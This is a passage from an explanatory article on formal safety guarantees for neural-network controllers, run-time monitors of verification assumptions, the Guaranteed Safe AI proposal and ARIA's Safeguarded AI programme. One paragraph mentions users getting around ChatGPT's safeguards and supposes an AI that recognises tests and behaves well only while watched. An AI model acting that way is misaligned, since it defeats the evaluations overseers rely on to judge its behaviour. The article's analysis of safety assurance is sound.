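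Here the choice between regions and moments hardly mattered. At 95% confidence, the best result from regions kept the car 21.1 cm from the walls, and the best from moments 20.0 cm. Both fall short of the 30 cm in the 2020 study, but this task is harder because the starting area is larger and the proof allows for errors in perception. Most of the proofs took around 200 hours of computing. To limit the number of branches, Geng and colleagues merge similar ones into a single larger set. Raising the limit from 50 branches to 500 increased the computing time from 74 to 336 hours but added only a centimetre to the 19.9 cm clearance.

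Both papers hold the test conditions fixed. In Mountain Car, the network trained on images with altered contrast and then had to work with blurred ones, which the papers present as a test under changed conditions. This changed the conditions for the network, but the runs that set the bounds had the same blur as the runs that tested them, so the guarantee was not tested under a change. The racing-car study reports no drives on a physical car.

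### Checking the assumptions on the move

Measuring a bound beforehand can't show that today's corridor is different, but a *run-time monitor* can if it checks whether the proof's assumptions still hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, including Ivanov, built such monitors for three kinds of assumption: that the machine started in a state the proof covers, that its motion follows the equations, and that its sensors' behavior matches the observation model.

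Each monitor gives a probability that its assumption holds, and a formula combines these probabilities. If two assumptions must both hold, the simplest formula multiplies the probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Since the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, the true chance of safety should be at least as high as the chance that they hold.

In one experiment, Mountain Car had either the usual hill or a steeper one that the proof did not cover, with biased readings of position and speed. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and the biases lay within the verified set. Another tested whether the last six readings fitted the equations for the usual hill. In the other, a simulated underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, and a fin got stuck in a third of the runs.

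When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%, so a broken assumption was a good sign of trouble. It would not have been if the proofs' assumptions had been much stricter than safety requires. Ruchkin and colleagues measured how well the monitors predicted safety by the chance that a moment with a safe outcome receives higher confidence than one with an unsafe outcome. Random guessing would score 0.5. Multiplying the two monitors' confidences scored 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the underwater vehicle, better than either monitor alone for both vehicles.

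That is useful but well short of a guarantee, because the paper proves limits on how far the combined confidence can be from the truth only for two monitors and under assumptions about their independence. The limits are also loose. For the two Mountain Car monitors, whose largest measured errors were 0.157 and 0.322, the limit on the average error of the product is above 0.5, while the measured error was 0.087.

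Overconfidence was the more serious problem. At some confidence levels, the combined monitor overestimated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points. The team tried to correct this by penalising overconfidence during calibration, which worked for the underwater vehicle but not for the car. One of the car's monitors became more cautious on average but less cautious when it was at least 90% confident, where a mistake would do the most harm. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than the final check on safety.

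A warning helps only if something can still be done. The paper mentions switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery manoeuvre or asking a human for help, but tests none of these. Time is also short, because at its top speed of 2.4 m/s the racing car would cover about 1.4 m while a monitor collected six readings at ten scans a second.

Ivanov's Air Force award of July 2025 is for work on recovery from failures. According to RPI, the project combines machine learning with formal verification so that unmanned aircraft and high-speed vehicles can respond to critical failures in real time. Ivanov says he wants them to "recover in ways we can trust." The announcement describes a plan and reports no results. A proof for a recovery manoeuvre would have to cover the states a failure could leave the machine in, and these may vary more than starting positions within a 20 cm strip of a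 corridor.

### The assumptions that remain

Ruchkin's group complained in the University of Florida's *Ivan receives the NSF CAREER Award* that "everyone and their brother are chasing guarantees" for autonomous systems while overlooking the assumptions. The racing car supports this complaint, and Ivanov and his co-authors deserve credit for showing it. In *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, the abstract of the grant behind that award, Ruchkin adds that engineers struggle even to formalise their assumptions when a system learns from large amounts of data. The planned products include a catalogue of typical assumptions, according to the University of Florida's *Ruchkin Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2025).

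Conformal bounds answer part of the complaint, because they replace a guess about the size of sensor errors with a measurement and need no theory of why the errors occur. Like other guarantees from samples, though, they hold only under the conditions of the recorded runs, including the same controller. Bounds measured in the covered corridor would have guaranteed nothing in the unmodified one. Measuring in the unmodified corridor would have produced valid bounds for it, but rays disappeared so often there that the bounds might have been too wide to prove anything. Waite and colleagues leave to future work the problem of extending a guarantee from a simulator or laboratory to the deployed system, which they call the off-model problem.

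The equations of motion are also an assumption. The racing car's proofs assume that its tyres never slip, which is reasonable at 2.4 m/s (about 5 mph), but the car can reach 40 mph. TEA Lab, Ruchkin's group, has since developed a way to detect slip and estimate tyre friction from a racing car's sensors, so a monitor could in principle check this assumption during a drive.

Monitors depend on data that may be faulty. In another grant abstract, *Confidently Safe Autonomy Under Anomalies*, Ruchkin warns that anomalous data can make safety monitoring ineffective. For example, a missing laser ray could mislead both the controller and the monitor.

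The most direct answer to the complaint would be to measure how well a verified model matches the real system and report the result with the proof. Jordan Peper, Yan Miao, Sayan Mitra and Ruchkin proposed a method for this in 2025. They build a model of a camera-guided system in which the probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. They verify the model to obtain a guarantee, then separately measure how far that guarantee applies to the real world. TEA Lab also reports transferring guarantees to a real image-based system from a world model, which is a network that learns to predict what the sensors will show next. The group had removed the randomness from the world model to make it easier to verify. This made its pictures slightly worse but, to the group's surprise, made it behave more like the real system.

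## Does the case carry over to more general AI systems?

Ivanov's papers concern vehicles and medical devices, with topics such as attacks on vehicle sensors, blood oxygen during surgery and false alarms from hospital monitors. His 2025 course *Safe Autonomy* deals with the weaknesses of neural networks and with physical systems that they control. He does not appear to have commented publicly on advanced AI, its regulation, or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). However, other researchers have proposed similar guarantees for AI in general.

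### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The closest proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three parts, each with a counterpart in the racing-car study:

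| Part | Purpose | Counterpart for the racing car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system affects its surroundings | Equations for the car's motion and its laser readings |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | Verisig's reachable sets |

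The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs or an upper limit on the probability of a violation, so both Verisig's proofs and the later conformal bounds have the right form. But Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, whereas Verisig takes the model as given. The racing car's model did not meet that requirement in the unmodified corridor because its sensor equations did not account for missing laser rays.

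Their case against relying on tests goes further than Ivanov's. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, which a steering network that receives 21 distances cannot do. If a general system can, even passing many tests may be little evidence of how it will behave in use. General AI therefore needs something beyond testing even more than the car does.

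Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a million miles of safe driving may stop being good evidence if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars. A proof would fail for the same reason if its world model assumed that drivers would behave as they did before. The proof still has an advantage, because that assumption is written down and a monitor can check it.

### Safeguarded AI

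The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme along these lines, *Safeguarded AI*, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan was to use frontier AI for valuable tasks under mathematical guarantees and, by succeeding, to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". Nine British teams were to develop methods for such guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

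Dalrymple then cancelled the phase that would have developed specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, although the first-round projects continue. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

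Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also gives a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The cancelled round was the part of the programme closest to Ivanov's work, so the programme will now provide less evidence about whether guarantees for physical systems scale, though neither ARIA nor Ammann says such guarantees turned out to be impossible. Software is also easier to prove things about, because the rules of a programming language define what a program does, while no comparable rules define a physical setting such as a corridor. There is evidence that proofs about software can hold up in practice. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks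 by testers, even on a manned helicopter.

### Can anyone write the world model?

Andrew Dickson doubts that the case carries over. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees would be very hard. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling biology to this standard would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

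People are at least as hard to model. A proof that a chatbot never harms anyone would need equations for how users react to what it writes, as well as a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm separately for each setting.

A co-author of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepting most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusion. The co-author argues that society will face much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and that AI will become much better at mathematics. More powerful adversaries are a reason to want guarantees, and better mathematical ability is a reason to expect more proofs, but neither provides the missing model of biology.

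Tegmark argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The comparison supports quantitative bounds, but not proofs. Drug companies get their figures by testing samples of patients in clinical trials, because nobody can derive a drug's effects from the rules of biology.

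A better reply to Dickson is that a guarantee can be confined to a narrow task, such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers have usable equations and can define "harm" as a blackout. Ivanov's results partly support this. Verifying the racing car required no theory of society, and the 0.3 m rule was easy to state. Verisig proved that ten controllers satisfied the rule in the model.

But the model was incomplete even for this narrow task, as the crashes in the unmodified corridor showed. The narrowness did make the failure easier to diagnose and reduce, since the car crashed much less often with the reflective surfaces covered. It is hard to see an equivalent step for a system that talks to millions of people about anything they like.

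Confining general AI systems also makes them less useful, since people use them largely because they aren't limited to one task. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think such software can compete as a replacement for generally capable AI.

### From 400 neurons to billions of parameters

The largest controller Verisig has proved safe in a closed loop had 400 neurons and about 41,000 parameters. OpenVLA, a 2024 model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, has seven billion parameters, about 170,000 times as many. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, more than four million times as many as the controller. Verification tools may be unable even to store such networks. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, warns that writing a network down may crash a proof assistant, a program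 for constructing proofs that the computer checks.

The set of situations to cover is also harder to describe, so faster computers alone would not close the gap. For the car, it was a strip 20 cm wide. For a kitchen robot, it would have to include every image its camera might record in any kitchen. A language model has a finite set of possible prompts, but a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 fragments. A verifier also cannot easily treat similar prompts as a group, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request.

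Errors would also have more chances to build up. The car's seven-second drive took 70 passes through its network. A language model usually makes one pass for each fragment of text it writes, so an answer of 1,000 fragments takes about 1,000 passes. Each fragment also becomes part of the input for the next pass.

### Verifying the parts around the network

Ruchkin, who shares the perception grant with Ivanov, and his colleagues propose an alternative in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng et al., 2026). They recommend concentrating proofs on the parts around a large model. The model's output would pass through an interface with a stated meaning, such as a list of nearby objects with their positions and uncertainties. They cite the conformal perception bounds by Ivanov's group as an example of what such an interface could specify.

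During operation, a monitor would check the main controller and switch to a simpler, verified one when necessary. Suppose the car that needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s never goes faster than that. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers at most 2 m between checks, so the backup must start braking as soon as a check shows less than 42 m remaining. With accurate measurements and working brakes, the car stops in time regardless of the main controller's size, whether it has 400 neurons or seven billion parameters.

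This avoids the problem of size, but it still depends on perception. A conformal bound can allow for a half-metre error in a pedestrian's estimated position. If the network misses the pedestrian, there is no position error to bound, much as a missing laser ray gives no distance to correct. Zheng and colleagues want components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, but a network that misses a pedestrian may not report anything unusual.

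The method also requires a safe fallback action. A car can usually brake and a chatbot can decline to answer, but the chatbot's monitor would first have to recognise a harmful answer, which brings back the problem of defining harm.

### Does it matter how a system decides?

Joseph Sifakis, a pioneer of formal verification, thinks verifying behaviour is not enough. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) distinguishes behavioural properties, which can be defined from a system's inputs and outputs, from cognitive ones, which depend on how it reaches its decisions. If a car runs a red light, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it lacked the rule or gave something else priority over it.

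For the racing car, this makes little difference to safety. If a proof covers every state the car can reach, and its assumptions hold, the car will stay clear of the walls whatever its reasons for steering as it does. Reasons matter more when the evidence covers only some situations, because they help to predict what the system will do in the others. If a car runs a red light because it hasn't learned the rule, it will probably run others, but it probably won't if it was making way for an ambulance. The argument is therefore strongest for general systems, where exhaustive proofs are least likely.

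Ivanov and his co-authors' central claim is that a safe network does not guarantee a safe vehicle. Sifakis adds that individually safe agents can be dangerous in combination. For safety-critical tasks he wants failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 11,000 years of operation, which he considers impossible with current AI components. The 95% guarantee for the racing car with perception errors covers a five-second drive. Over an hour of such drives, the guarantee would allow an average of up to 36 in which the car left the proven sets, though not all of these would end in a crash.

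### What cheaper proofs would change

The work needed to prove a system correct has usually grown steeply with the system's size. Ammann expects AI agents to change this and lists *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) as further reading. In that paper, Hubert and colleagues trained an AI system to write computer-checked proofs for competition math problems. These problems involve no physical machine, so any implications for Ivanov's work are inferences.

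Cheaper proofs would probably help most where a safety proof resembles ordinary mathematics. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the work into two parts:

ψ(N) and, for every f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Here N is the network, S the conventional software, W the model of the world and Φ the safety property. A specialised solver checks the first part, that the network meets a requirement ψ. People use a proof assistant to prove the second, that any controller meeting ψ keeps the whole system safe.

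Their example is a car in a crosswind on a road whose edges are 3 units from the centre. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. If x is the latest reading and y the one before, the network must change the car's sideways velocity by y − 2x, give or take less than 1.25. Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels everything from the car's past except the errors, which leaves

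next position = change in wind + earlier sensor error − 2 × latest sensor error + network's deviation

The car therefore stays less than 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3 units from the centre, and on the road, however long it drives. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in four proof assistants and also obtained a guarantee for a medical device, again with no time limit.

AI agents could plausibly write the second part of such proofs and search for a suitable ψ, the step that now takes the most expertise. Mistakes would matter less than usual, because the proof assistant rejects invalid arguments. Ammann hopes for something similar with *neural certificates*. A certificate is a function whose existence implies that a system is safe or stable, such as an energy-like quantity that falls at every step until the system settles. Certificates are hard to find but much easier to check, so AI can search for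 them while a small trusted program checks the results.

The first part would benefit less, because establishing what a large network does over a whole range of inputs mainly takes computation, as does finding Verisig's reachable sets. Agents might invent better algorithms or train networks that are easier to verify, but being good at writing proofs doesn't itself reduce the computation needed.

Making proofs easier to produce would not make their assumptions true. If a reflection put the crosswind car's sensor off by 0.5 instead of 0.25, the sum would come to 3.75 and the car could leave the road, even though every step of the proof would still be valid. Likewise, a computer-checked proof for the racing car would not have protected it from the shiny walls. Mathematicians agree on the statement of an olympiad problem, but a safety theorem depends on a description of a physical corridor, which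 may be wrong. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

AI could help with that audit. Zheng and colleagues describe SAFE, a system that turns accident reports into simulated test scenarios, and they recommend treating any AI-proposed specification as a hypothesis to check. Ivanov's team might well have learned about the problem with reflective surfaces from a model trained on text about laser sensors. But someone would still have had to measure how often rays disappeared in that corridor.
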